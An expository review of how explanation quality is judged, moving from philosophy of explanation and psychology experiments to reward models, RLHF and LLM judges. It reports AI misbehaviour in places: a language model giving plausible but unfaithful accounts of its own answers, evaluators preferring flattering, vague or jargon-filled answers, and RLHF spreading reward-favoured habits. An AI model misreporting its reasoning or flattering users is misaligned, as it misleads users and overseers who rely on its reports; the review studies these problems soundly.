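# Measuring explanation quality: how evaluators weigh generality against detail

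## What is being judged: generality, detail, vagueness and length

An explanation is an answer to a why-question, such as why a bridge fell, why prices rose, or why a program turned down a loan application. Measuring its quality means grading it or ranking it against another explanation of the same thing. Teachers and referees have long done this. It is now also an engineering problem, because companies that build language models (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text) collect these judgements and train their models on them. Much of the difficulty is that an explanation can fail by being either too vague or too detailed. Someone who asks why a bridge fell learns little from "structural problems", and may learn no more from forty pages about every bolt.

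Philosophers call the event, fact or behaviour that needs explaining the *explanandum*, and the sentences that account for it the *explanans*. Both terms are central to a model that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* credits with shaping most of the later debate. A text can be accurate and still explain nothing, as when a bird guide describes a species perfectly but doesn't tell a biologist why the species looks or behaves as it does.

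### One accident, six answers

One of the encyclopedia's standard examples of explanation is the police explaining a traffic accident by saying that the driver was speeding and there was ice on the road. Suppose the car left the road at a bend and hit a tree, and someone asks why. The figures in these six answers are illustrative.

| Answer | Text | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | Conditions were rather poor that morning and the driver was perhaps not being as careful as he might have been. | 20 |
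| General and exact | A car slides off a bend whenever holding the curve takes more grip than tyres and road can supply, and the grip needed rises with the square of the speed. | 30 |
| Detailed and relevant | The driver took a bend of 50 metres' radius at 60 km/h, on ice that let tyres hold that bend only up to 25 km/h. | 25 |
| Padded | The driver took a bend of 50 metres' radius at 60 km/h, on ice that let tyres hold that bend only up to 25 km/h. The car was blue, the tree was a lime planted in 1931, and the driver, a dentist, was due at his surgery at nine. | 49 |
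| Long and vague | Many factors may have played a part here. The conditions, the state of the road and the driver's own choices all matter in cases of this kind, and each can to some degree add to the effect of the others, so that it would be a mistake to look for one simple cause. | 53 |
| Short and specific | Ice, taken at 60 km/h. | 5 |

Generality is the range of cases to which an explanation applies. The general answer applies to every car on every bend, yet it is exact. On a flat road, a car begins to slide at a speed of √(μgr), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²) and r is the radius of the bend. With r = 50 metres and μ = 0.1, a reasonable value for ice, the limit is 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. On dry asphalt, with μ near 0.7, the limit is about 67 km/h. The general answer leaves out which of these roads the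 driver was on.

Detail is how finely an explanation specifies the case at hand. The detailed answer is about one bend on one morning, and a reader who has the formula can work out that the same car at the same speed would have stayed on a dry road. Adding detail often makes an explanation less general, since each particular narrows the range of cases it covers, but an explanation can have plenty of both. Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation to include at least one law of nature and, for a single event, the particular circumstances as well, so that a description of the event could be deduced from them. Together, the general answer and the detailed one come close to meeting these requirements.

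Vagueness is a failure to commit to definite claims. Charles Sanders Peirce had much the same idea in his 1902 dictionary entry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* quotes. He called a proposition vague when the speaker's habits of language neither clearly allow nor clearly exclude some possible states of things. The vague answer leaves open whether a light frost amounts to "rather poor" conditions and whether 45 km/h would have been careful. Nobody can check it, because nobody can tell what would count against it.

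People often confuse vagueness with generality, partly because "vague" can mean "too general" in everyday use. The encyclopedia's counterexample is the term "prime number", which covers infinitely many cases but has no borderline ones. A statement can also be vague without being general, as in "this driver took this bend rather fast", which concerns one driver and one bend. An evaluator (any person or model that grades an explanation) told to penalise vagueness could easily mark down the general answer in the table wrongly.

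Length is the number of words, and it doesn't track any of the other properties. The long and vague answer is the longest of the six but rules out almost nothing. The five-word answer could be false in two ways, since there might have been no ice and the speed might have been different.

The padded answer is worse than the answer it extends, even though it is true, definite and more detailed. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called irrelevancies "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". In his example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. This outcome follows validly from a true generalisation about men who take the pills, but the pills do not explain it. Under Salmon's test, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B in a population A only if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). For men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills. Similarly,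 a car on that ice at 60 km/h is as likely to leave the road if it is blue as if it is red. The test identifies padding well enough, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, statistical relevance does not establish what causes what.

Relevance also depends on the explanandum. If the question is why the driver was doing 60 in the first place, the appointment at nine becomes the best thing in the padded answer. And relevant detail can itself be excessive. Tyre temperature affects grip, but an answer with the temperature of each tyre to a tenth of a degree would be too granular for nearly any reader. (Whether dropping relevant detail makes an explanation better, or merely easier to read, is a matter of dispute among philosophers.)

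The more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its comparison of vagueness with generality. If a driver was doing 57 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, "the driver was speeding" is true but "the driver was doing 60" is false. An evaluator who rewards detail for its own sake therefore encourages writers to risk being wrong.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

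Explanations of AI systems bring a further complication. Suppose that software was driving the car, and that after the crash its log contains the line "Speed held at 60 km/h because the sensors indicated a dry road." The line is short, specific and relevant. It may also misdescribe the software, which perhaps holds 60 whatever the sensors indicate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate the two properties at stake. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the system reached its decision. (Research on hallucination uses "faithful" in another sense, for output that matches the user's input, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes.)

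Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give an example of a language model explaining its own answer plausibly but not faithfully. The model had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. It chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throw-ins. Either explanation might satisfy a reader who knows little football, but neither mentions the order of the options, which is what had changed.

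Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the demand for user-friendly systems is raising plausibility at the expense of faithfulness. They argue for this without measuring it, and the existing measurements suggest a looser relation between the two. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), GPT-4o rated plausibility on six aspects, such as clarity and sufficiency, and its scores correlated positively with a measure of faithfulness, though on a small sample. *LExT* (2025) reports separate scores for the two properties on medical questions, with Llama and Gemma models high on both and Phi 3.5 and Meditron low on both. But these results compare models, and knowing that better models tend to do better on both measures is little help in judging whether a particular persuasive explanation is unfaithful.

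Asking people can't settle whether an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could see whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Nor does it help to check whether users make better decisions with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. That leaves indirect tests, such as changing the sensor reading and seeing whether the car slows down. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), all current tests of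 faithfulness are proxies like this, their results vary across tasks and models, and how to validate them is still an open problem.

### Who does the judging

A human rater reads a question and one or more responses, sometimes with written guidelines, and then chooses between the responses or rates them. This is slow and expensive, which is the main reason people use models instead.

An LLM judge is a general language model that is prompted to grade. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the format used by its specially trained grading models, which fits a prompted judge equally well. The model receives the task instruction, the input, one or more responses and a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. It returns a score and a written justification. The score may be an integer from 1 to 5 for a single response, a choice between two responses, or a verdict of true or false.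 The justification is itself a model's explanation of its own behaviour, so the worry about faithfulness applies to it too.

A reward model is trained on preferences to score responses. The standard form takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number without giving reasons. Developers usually make one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a layer that produces a single value, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. Anugraha and colleagues complain that a score such as 0.6543 could stand for helpfulness, correctness, coherence or a mixture of these, so the user has to guess.

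The number gets what meaning it has from comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the detailed answer about the accident scores 2 and the vague answer scores 1, the gap is 1, and the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers the detailed answer is σ(1), about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, and equal scores would give 0.5. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, we can use the scores to tell whether one explanation is rated above another, but not whether either is good.

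Developers fit the reward model's scores to many pairs of responses in which a rater chose one and rejected the other. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores a detailed answer one point above a vague one, the loss is 0.31 when the rater also chose the detailed answer and 1.31 when the rater chose the vague one. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, which depends on which answers raters chose but not on why they chose them. If raters pick a padded answer over a lean one 73 times in 100, perhaps because it looks thorough, a reward model that fits those choices will score the padded answer one point higher.

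### From a taste to a habit

Reward models are used mainly to train other models. Lambert describes the basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

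Most versions penalise the model for drifting away from where it started. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives a form in which the optimiser maximises the average of r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where y is a response, π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives it, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact maximum is reached when π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/λ).

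Suppose padding earns the one-point bonus and the starting model writes the padded and lean answers equally often. With λ = 1, the trained model writes the padded answer 73% of the time, which matches the raters' split. The share rises to 88% with λ = 0.5 and above 99% with λ = 0.2. Real training runs do not reach the exact maximum, but the direction is clear enough. When λ is small, the model nearly always writes the answer that only a mild majority of raters prefer.

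OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's commercial models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this signal tended to score responses with the creature words above responses to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI later found many of the creature words in the example responses used to train GPT-5.5, a model that never launched with that personality. The case concerns vocabulary, and the account is the company's own reconstruction, but the mechanism is not specific to goblins.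 A reward that slightly favours extra detail, or safe generalities, could spread those habits in the same way. Lambert treats every learned reward as at best a proxy for what people want, and lists a bias towards length among the known problems of RLHF.

How an evaluator weighs detail against generality therefore affects far more text than the evaluator reads. Do human raters, LLM judges and reward models prefer the level of detail an explanation should have? And can anyone determine that level without relying on their judgments?

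## Whether leaving out detail improves an explanation

Philosophers agree that the colour of the car has no place in an explanation of why it left the road. They disagree about details that had some influence but didn't determine the outcome, such as the temperature of the tyres. Some think that leaving out such a detail always makes the explanation worse. On this view, as Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation*, an ideal explanation would give every relevant factor at the highest precision, and people fall short of it because they have limited knowledge and time. The philosopher Peter Railton accordingly treats abstraction as a fair compromise rather than an improvement.

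In *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, Lombrozo (2012) draws a related distinction between complete and selected explanations. When Carl orders carrot cake instead of chocolate cake, the complete explanation could in principle go back to the origin of the universe, while the selected one is that carrot cake is his favourite. "Cake is delicious" would not explain why he chose one cake over the other. If Railton is right, the selected explanation is an excerpt from the complete one, and adding detail would improve it until the reader lost patience.

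Alan Garfinkel thought that adding irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse. Suppose we explain a crash by the car's high speed and the driver's blue shirt. The speed alone would explain many crashes, but with the shirt included, we need a new explanation for a crash at the same speed in which the driver wore red. Garfinkel called such explanations "too true to be good". He also pointed out that people often want an explanation to help prevent the next accident, and the shirt is useless or distracting for that purpose.

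The shirt is an easy case because it had no influence at all. Michael Strevens would also remove some factors that did have an influence. An apple takes about two seconds to fall from a tree. The moon pulls on it slightly, but the fall would still take about two seconds without the moon, so on Strevens's account the explanation is better if it leaves the moon out. He keeps only the difference-makers, the factors without which the event would not have occurred. Which factors these are depends on how we describe the event. If someone asked why the fall took exactly as long as it did, to a billionth of a second, the explanation would have to include the moon.

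### Just enough cause for the effect

Stephen Yablo illustrates the same idea with a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet card. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, takes it as intuitive that "because the card was red" explains the pecking better than "because the card was scarlet". Yablo calls the better answer's advantage *proportionality*, meaning that the cause contains just enough detail to account for the effect.

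James Woodward, partly in joint work with Christopher Hitchcock, has tried to make this exact. On his *interventionist* theory, we explain an event by identifying changes to its causes that would have changed the event. A minimal explanation of why a variable Y had the value it did has two parts:

- a true statement that some other variable X had a certain value;
- a claim of the form Y = f(X) that correctly gives the values Y would have had if someone had set X differently, with at least one of those settings changing Y.

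In the pigeon example, let Red be 1 if the card is red and 0 otherwise, and let Peck be 1 if the pigeon pecks and 0 otherwise. The explanation is then that Red = 1 and Peck = Red. If someone had swapped the card for a green one, the pigeon would not have pecked.

Proportionality adds two conditions. The explanation should convey accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and it should not distinguish between states of the cause that lead to the same effect. "Because it was scarlet" fails the first condition if it means scarlet as opposed to any other colour, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card. A list of every shade and the pigeon's response to it would meet the first condition but fail the second, because it would distinguish scarlet from crimson even though both lead to pecking.

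Blanchard reports that Woodward has since given up the second condition because of an example from Shapiro and Sober. Suppose Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. It seems implausible that "Y was 6 because X was 3" is a worse explanation than "Y was 6 because X was 3 or 22". On the revised view, there is no deep reason to prefer "red" to the list of shades. Blanchard isn't entirely convinced, but if Woodward is right, fine detail doesn't make an explanation worse as long as the explanation makes clear which differences matter.

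Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, argues that philosophers who praise abstract explanations have had four different things in mind. In his main example, Eve hallucinates after taking mescaline. The dose needed to cause hallucinations depends on an animal's species, sex and body mass, and for Eve it is 1000 mg.

| Variety of abstractness | More abstract | Less abstract |
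| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad primary jurisdiction: the generalisation covers many individuals | A rule about all mammals | A rule about humans |
| Broad secondary jurisdiction: it covers many states those individuals could be in | A rule about every dose | A rule about doses of 0 to 1 mg and 5000 to 5001 mg only |
| Logical modesty: the stated facts commit the speaker to little | Eve took over 1000 mg | Eve took exactly 2500 mg |
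| Cognitive transparency: a reader can easily see what follows | Eve took over 1000 mg | Eve took over 10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)² mg |

An explanation can gain or lose any one of these without changing the other three. The first two are kinds of generality, and the third is a lack of detail. The fourth is a matter of wording, because the two statements in the last row are mathematically equivalent. An evaluator told to "prefer the more abstract explanation" could reasonably apply any of the four.

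Clarke also asks how each kind of generality is supposed to improve an explanation. Some philosophers, including Brad Weslake, hold that an explanation is better if it applies to more cases. A rule about all mammals certainly helps to explain why Mojo, a rhesus monkey, hallucinated, but it is much less obvious that it improves our understanding of Eve's hallucination. Philosophers who think that understanding consists in unifying phenomena will say that it does. On Hitchcock and Woodward's theory, covering Mojo does not improve the explanation of Eve's hallucination, but covering other doses that Eve might have taken does, because they judge an explanation by the questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different.

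Clarke explains how a less detailed answer could provide more understanding by looking at what short answers imply. Saying that Eve hallucinated because she took over 1000 mg implies that any dose above 1000 mg would have had the same effect and any dose below it would not. Saying that she took exactly 2500 mg implies only that 2500 mg was enough and that she would have been fine with none. The first answer covers more what-if questions, even though the second gives a more precise number.

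So the gain comes from the threshold. Clarke says explicitly that including the modest fact helps, and that this doesn't require excluding the bold one. The detailed answer about the icy bend included both, since it gave the driver's speed as 60 km/h and the limit for that bend as 25. Deleting the 60 would shorten the answer but would not obviously improve it in any other way.

Irrelevant facts, by contrast, can make an explanation incorrect, Clarke thinks, and not just waste the reader's time. "Eve took over 1000 mg and is a lawyer" is true, but as an explanation of why Eve hallucinated, it suggests either that she would not have hallucinated in some other profession, or that as a lawyer she would have hallucinated on any dose. Both suggestions are false. This objection applies to what Clarke calls laconic explanations, which leave the generalisation unstated. If the explanation states the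 generalisation, the reader has less need to guess why it mentions her profession.

### What stops the slide into emptiness

If an explanation improves by covering more of the ways an event could come about, it is unclear when to stop leaving out detail. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that Woodward's principle either can't be used to choose between levels of detail or leads to an explanation so abstract that it is nearly vacuous.

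She also gives the example of a car crashing on a bend. One explanation uses a variable with the values "50 mph" and "20 mph", and another uses a variable with the values "over 30 mph" and "not over 30 mph". The second explanation seems better, but both satisfy proportionality read literally, so it gives us no reason to prefer the second. The car crashes at 50 mph and not at 20 mph, so the first variable's values also correspond to different outcomes, and it draws no unnecessary distinctions.

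The obvious repair is to require the variable's values to cover all the circumstances that could bring about the event or its absence. This makes "over 30 mph" the better explanation, but it also favors explanations that are too general. The pigeon would also have pecked if someone had tickled it or offered it food, so "because it saw red, or someone tickled it, or someone offered it food" covers more of the possibilities than "because it saw red" and counts as the better explanation. We can keep adding to the list until the explanation amounts to "something happened that was enough to make it peck". Every item on the list can be definite, so an evaluator who checks only for vagueness would accept the answer.

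Brian Weatherson calls this difficulty the Goldilocks problem. We want explanations that are neither too detailed nor too abstract, and it is hard to say why. Franklin-Hall attributes the problem to interventionists counting anything with at least two possible values as a variable, however gerrymandered. They need some rule about which variables are acceptable. She thinks every causal theory of explanation faces the problem in some form.

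Blanchard thinks interventionists already have the answer. On their theory, the purpose of an explanation is to identify changes that would have made a difference. Suppose the pigeon saw the red card and nobody tickled it or offered it food. From "it saw red" we can infer that a green card would have prevented the pecking. From "it saw red, or someone tickled it, or someone offered it food" we can't tell whether to change the card, stop the tickling or take away the food. The moderately abstract answer, "it saw red", is specific enough to identify what someone could have changed and abstract enough to capture how the pecking depended on it.

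This seems right to me as a diagnosis of the pigeon case, but it settles less than one might hope.

Blanchard limits his claim to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he considers the full list of causes appropriate, so the right level of abstraction depends on what is being explained.

Other proposals weigh abstraction against a second consideration. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, suggests trading off abstraction against stability (roughly, how well a causal connection holds when circumstances change) to decide which of an event's many necessary factors to call causes and which to leave in the background. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* examines whether Woodward's theory ever recommends "lossy compression", which means discarding differences that affect the outcome but are too small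 to matter. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation*, notes that proportionality is intuitive but has proved difficult to state clearly and consistently. Evaluators cannot yet use the theory to determine the correct level of detail. The arguments for omitting irrelevant facts and for stating thresholds are fairly strong, but the argument for deleting accurate and relevant numbers is much weaker.

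### The landslide and the strawberries

Bechlivanidis and colleagues tested whether ordinary people prefer explanations that leave out detail. They recruited 61 participants for each of two experiments through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One group read an invented newspaper report about a landslide, and the other read one about a poor strawberry harvest. Participants then rated three explanations of the event on sliders from "poor" to "excellent". The report's key facts stayed on the screen so that nobody would treat the task as a memory test.

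The abstract explanation of the landslide cited fine sandy particles, sparse vegetation and a steep slope. The concrete one gave the particles' diameter as 2/64 of an inch, the vegetation cover as 13% and the slope as 37 degrees. A third version, which the researchers call "irrelevant", kept those figures and added that the particles were light brown, that the vegetation was non-edible and that the hill was five miles north of the site of a lilac festival. In the strawberry explanations, the "extremely strong winds" of the abstract version became "77-mph winds" in the concrete version and 77-mph winds blowing from the east in the irrelevant one.

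Participants preferred the concrete version to the abstract one in both experiments (d = 0.47 for the landslide and d = 0.53 for the strawberries). Here d is the average difference between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about seven participants in ten preferred the concrete version. Participants also preferred the irrelevant version to the abstract one (d = 0.3 and 0.4), and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the concrete version.

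The participants knew that the festival was irrelevant. After the ratings, the researchers asked them whether each factor was a cause of the event and whether it affected the particular way the event happened. On both questions, participants rated the irrelevant factors far below the others. They scored abstract and concrete factors similarly, except in the landslide experiment, where they were significantly more willing to call the abstract factors causes. People could evidently tell which facts were causally relevant, but this had little effect on how they rated the explanations.

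One weakness of the design as a test of the philosophers' prescription is that the abstract explanations used vague words ("steep", "sparse", "very low"). Clarke's modest statement, that Eve took over 1000 mg, is less detailed than the exact dose but just as definite, and it gives a threshold. None of the abstract explanations gave the angle beyond which the hill would slip. However, the researchers also ran a version of the strawberry or landslide materials with numerical ranges, such as "low temperature (0–5 degrees Celsius)", and the ratings stayed the same.

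That counts against the idea that people simply like to see numbers. But a range around the actual value doesn't give the threshold, so a reader can't tell from it whether six degrees would have saved the plants.

Each of four more experiments used short explanations of a dozen everyday events. In one scenario, Michael has a road accident after drinking eight vodka shots and three glasses of gin and tonic at Joe's bar. The concrete explanation listed the drinks, the abstract one cited "an excessive amount of alcohol", and the irrelevant one added to the list of drinks that he had them at Joe's bar. The last two experiments used new scenarios, and in the final one the researchers chose concrete terms that most readers would not understand. For example, the concrete explanation of a warehouse fire cited ethyl chloride, while the abstract one cited a highly flammable material.

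| Comparison | Participants | Mean ratings | Across the 12 scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete v. irrelevant, first set | 61 | 76.2 v. 69.7 | Irrelevant higher in 2 |
| Concrete v. abstract, first set | 60 | 77.1 v. 67.3 | Concrete higher in 10 |
| Concrete v. irrelevant, second set | 44 | 74.7 v. 73.7 (not significant) | Concrete higher in 6 |
| Concrete but obscure v. abstract | 36 | 68.2 v. 82.5 | Abstract higher in 11 |

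Participants therefore still preferred concrete explanations to abstract ones when the events were new, but this preference reversed when the concrete term hid the cause. Nearly everyone recognizes eight vodkas and three gins as an excessive amount of alcohol, so the list conveys both the difference-maker and the particulars. "Ethyl chloride" conveys the difference-maker only to people who know that it burns. This is Clarke's cognitive transparency, which depends on the reader. A chemist might well have preferred the obscure version, although the experiment didn't test this.

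The results on irrelevant details are less consistent. Participants penalised them in one of three experimental designs, and the researchers have no firm explanation for this. They first suspected that a third option on the screen, or the number of details, had kept participants from penalising the irrelevant versions in the landslide and strawberry experiments. The second set of scenarios counted against both ideas, because participants still didn't penalise the irrelevant version when it had one extra detail and appeared with one other option.

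### More causes and more words

A second line of research varies how many causes an explanation has. Jeffrey Zemla, who also worked on the landslide study, led experiments with real questions, described in Lim and Oppenheimer's *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (2020). One question was why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations, and another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an answer that joined the two. In a separate study of explanations from sites such as Reddit, Zemla and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between an explanation's complexity and how good people thought it was.

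Preferring the joint answer is reasonable if all of its causes are real, because it leaves out less of what happened. The finding gives little evidence about whether people want each cause described in more detail.

Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. They wrote four scenarios, such as a university having a great year, and gave each either one supporting fact or three. In their first study, 286 participants expected the three-fact versions to need more complex explanations (5.59 against 4.95 on a nine-point scale). In the second, 201 participants wrote their own explanations, using about 31 words for the complex events and 26 for the simple ones, but the number of causes they gave hardly changed. A fourth study, with 253 participants, kept the number of facts constant and varied whether they conflicted. People expected the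 conflicting facts to need the more complex explanation.

The third study is the most useful because its 523 participants rated explanations that other people had written. For complex events, each extra point of complexity on a ten-point scale went with a rise of 0.52 in satisfaction on a nine-point scale. For simple events, the rise was 0.24. The larger rise for complex events supports matching, but even for simple events people were more satisfied with more complex explanations. However, coders scored complexity by intuition, and across the explanations from the second study their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, so participants may largely have been rewarding length.

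Evaluators may also reward the appearance of expertise. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* reviews work by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, who showed people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena, with or without some mostly irrelevant neuroscience. People could generally tell the good explanations from the bad ones, but for non-experts the neuroscience narrowed the gap, mainly by making the bad explanations seem better. Later studies found that length and references to the brain each contribute to the effect. They also found that irrelevant material from a more basic science has a similar effect outside psychology, and that irrelevant mathematics makes a scientific abstract seem better. Lombrozo suggests that these errors are side effects of sensible habits, since jargon is often a sign of expertise and longer explanations usually contain more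 information.

### When people prefer simple and broad explanations

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In a 2007 study by Lombrozo, participants chose between explanations for an alien's two symptoms, sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome would cause both, while Morad's disease would cause only the sore minttels and a Humel infection only the spots. Most participants preferred the single disease to the pair, and a majority chose the pair only when it was ten times as likely. When the experimenters stated the probability of each explanation, participants chose the more likely one, so simplicity seems to matter mainly when people are unsure of the probabilities.

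In these studies, an explanation can be longer and still count as simpler. Later experiments by Pacer and Lombrozo separated the number of causes in an explanation from the number it leaves unexplained. Suppose a patient is losing weight and feels tired. We could cite lost appetite and insomnia, which are two unexplained causes. Or we could say that depression caused both, which makes three causes but leaves only depression unexplained. In fictional cases with this structure, people favoured the second kind of explanation because a common cause connected its parts.

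People also prefer broader explanations, but this preference reverses when the extra coverage is unverified. They judged a disease that accounted for three of a patient's symptoms to be a better explanation than one that accounted for a single symptom, even when the experimenters had stipulated that the disease was present. But if one disease raises the level of one substance in the blood, another raises the levels of that substance and a second one, and the test for the second substance hasn't come back, people tend to choose the first disease.

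Trying to explain something also makes people look for general rules. Participants in one set of studies saw eight imaginary creatures of two kinds. Body shape sorted six of the eight correctly, and a subtler feature of the feet sorted all of them. Participants asked to explain why each creature belonged to its kind were more likely to find the rule about feet than those who described the creatures or just studied them. In a later experiment, some participants had materials with no reliable rule. Among them, those who explained learned more slowly and made more mistakes, apparently because they kept looking for a pattern.

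### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the task. Participants in the disease experiments had to decide which explanation was true, and each additional independent cause made an explanation less probable. If each of two unrelated diseases affects one alien in ten, only one in a hundred has both. In the landslide experiment, the newspaper report had already established the slope, the soil and the festival, so an explanation could repeat any of them without risk of error. Outside the laboratory, added detail usually brings a risk of being wrong, and a rater often has no report to check it against.

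The reader's purpose also matters. Bechlivanidis and colleagues suggest that a policy maker who wants to prevent accidents might prefer an abstract explanation, while an insurance agent processing a claim wants the details of the specific accident. Their participants had neither goal and may have defaulted to looking back at the single event. They add that most of the philosophical work concerns regularities, such as landslides in general, and that how people would rate explanations of regularities is still unknown.

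The preference for detail may also be partly justified. In *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo defend explanations that take the form of a story. Asked why you moved to New Jersey, you might cite unemployment in Michigan, or you might describe running into a friend at a bar, hearing that she had lost her job, worrying, and starting to look around. The bar made no difference to the move, but mentioning it doesn't seem to spoil the story. They argue that such details help a listener simulate what happened and draw further conclusions from it. If you hear that a woman arrived at a beach wedding in a bathing suit and found everyone else in formal dress, you know at once how she felt. You would take longer to work that out from "she publicly violated a social norm because of a false belief". Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe the evidence as compelling but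 indirect, and much of it concerns how people process language rather than whether they learn more from one explanation than another.

### What a rating can certify

A reader's rating is good evidence of whether similar readers understand the explanation. The ethyl chloride result shows this, because participants marked down exactly the explanations whose wording hid the cause from them. A rating from one audience therefore doesn't apply to another that knows more or less chemistry.

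A high rating is poor evidence that the details in an explanation belong there. Participants in the landslide study gave high marks to an explanation with three facts that they themselves judged to be causally irrelevant. A high rating also can't show that an explanation has the right amount of detail, because people were more satisfied with more complex explanations even of simple events, and because the right amount depends on a purpose that the rating task may not have mentioned. And when the experimenter supplies the facts, as in the landslide study, the rating can't show whether people would notice that a precise figure was wrong.

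The participants did supply the information missing from their overall ratings when the researchers asked about each factor separately. Asking which details made a difference is therefore a better way to find out whether an explanation is too detailed than asking how good it is. People who label language models' answers are more often asked how good an answer is.

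## How reward models and LLM judges respond to vague and to detailed answers

Reward models learn from overall verdicts of this kind, but in the most direct test they lacked the preference for concrete detail that people showed in the landslide experiments. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models preferred a vague version of an answer to a more specific one in about 61% of pairs, and that human raters did so much less often.

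### Exaggerating one feature at a time

Ordinary answers make it hard to tell why a reward model gave a high score. Long answers tend to contain more detail, more lists and more technical terms, and any of these could have earned the score. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They did this for length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. The procedure, which David Reber and colleagues developed, has four steps:

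1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to exaggerate the feature.
3. GPT-4o rewrites that version to take the feature out again.
4. The evaluator compares the answers from steps 2 and 3.

The evaluator compares two answers that GPT-4o has rewritten and doesn't see the original. When GPT-4o makes an answer vaguer, it will also change other things, such as the tone, and an evaluator might react to those. Because both answers are rewrites, these side effects should appear in both and roughly cancel.

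The evaluators were four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three judges now have successors. The judges had to pick the better answer or declare a tie, and their prompt gave no criteria. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority choice counted as the human preference.

For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the evaluator prefers the exaggerated answer and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be 1 if the human majority prefers it and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs:

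Skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

For a reward model, mᵢ is 1 whenever the exaggerated answer gets the higher score, however small the gap.

A high skew isn't a fault in itself, since people may prefer the exaggerated version too. The reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so about as often, and miscalibration was lower for structure than for any other feature. A model and the human majority can also have equal skews and still disagree. If each prefers the flattering answer in 50 pairs out of 100, but never in the same pair, both skews are 50% and the miscalibration is 100%. For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to the human one, but they still went against the majority in 40.6% of pairs.

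The reward models' miscalibration, the rate at which they disagreed with people, averaged 39.4% over the five features and was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50% each. They chose the jargon-filled answer in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. Two evaluators choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 48.5% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). So for jargon, a reward model's choice was almost no help in predicting which answer people preferred.

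The LLM judges did no better on vagueness, which was one of the two features they handled worst, along with length. They also preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%.

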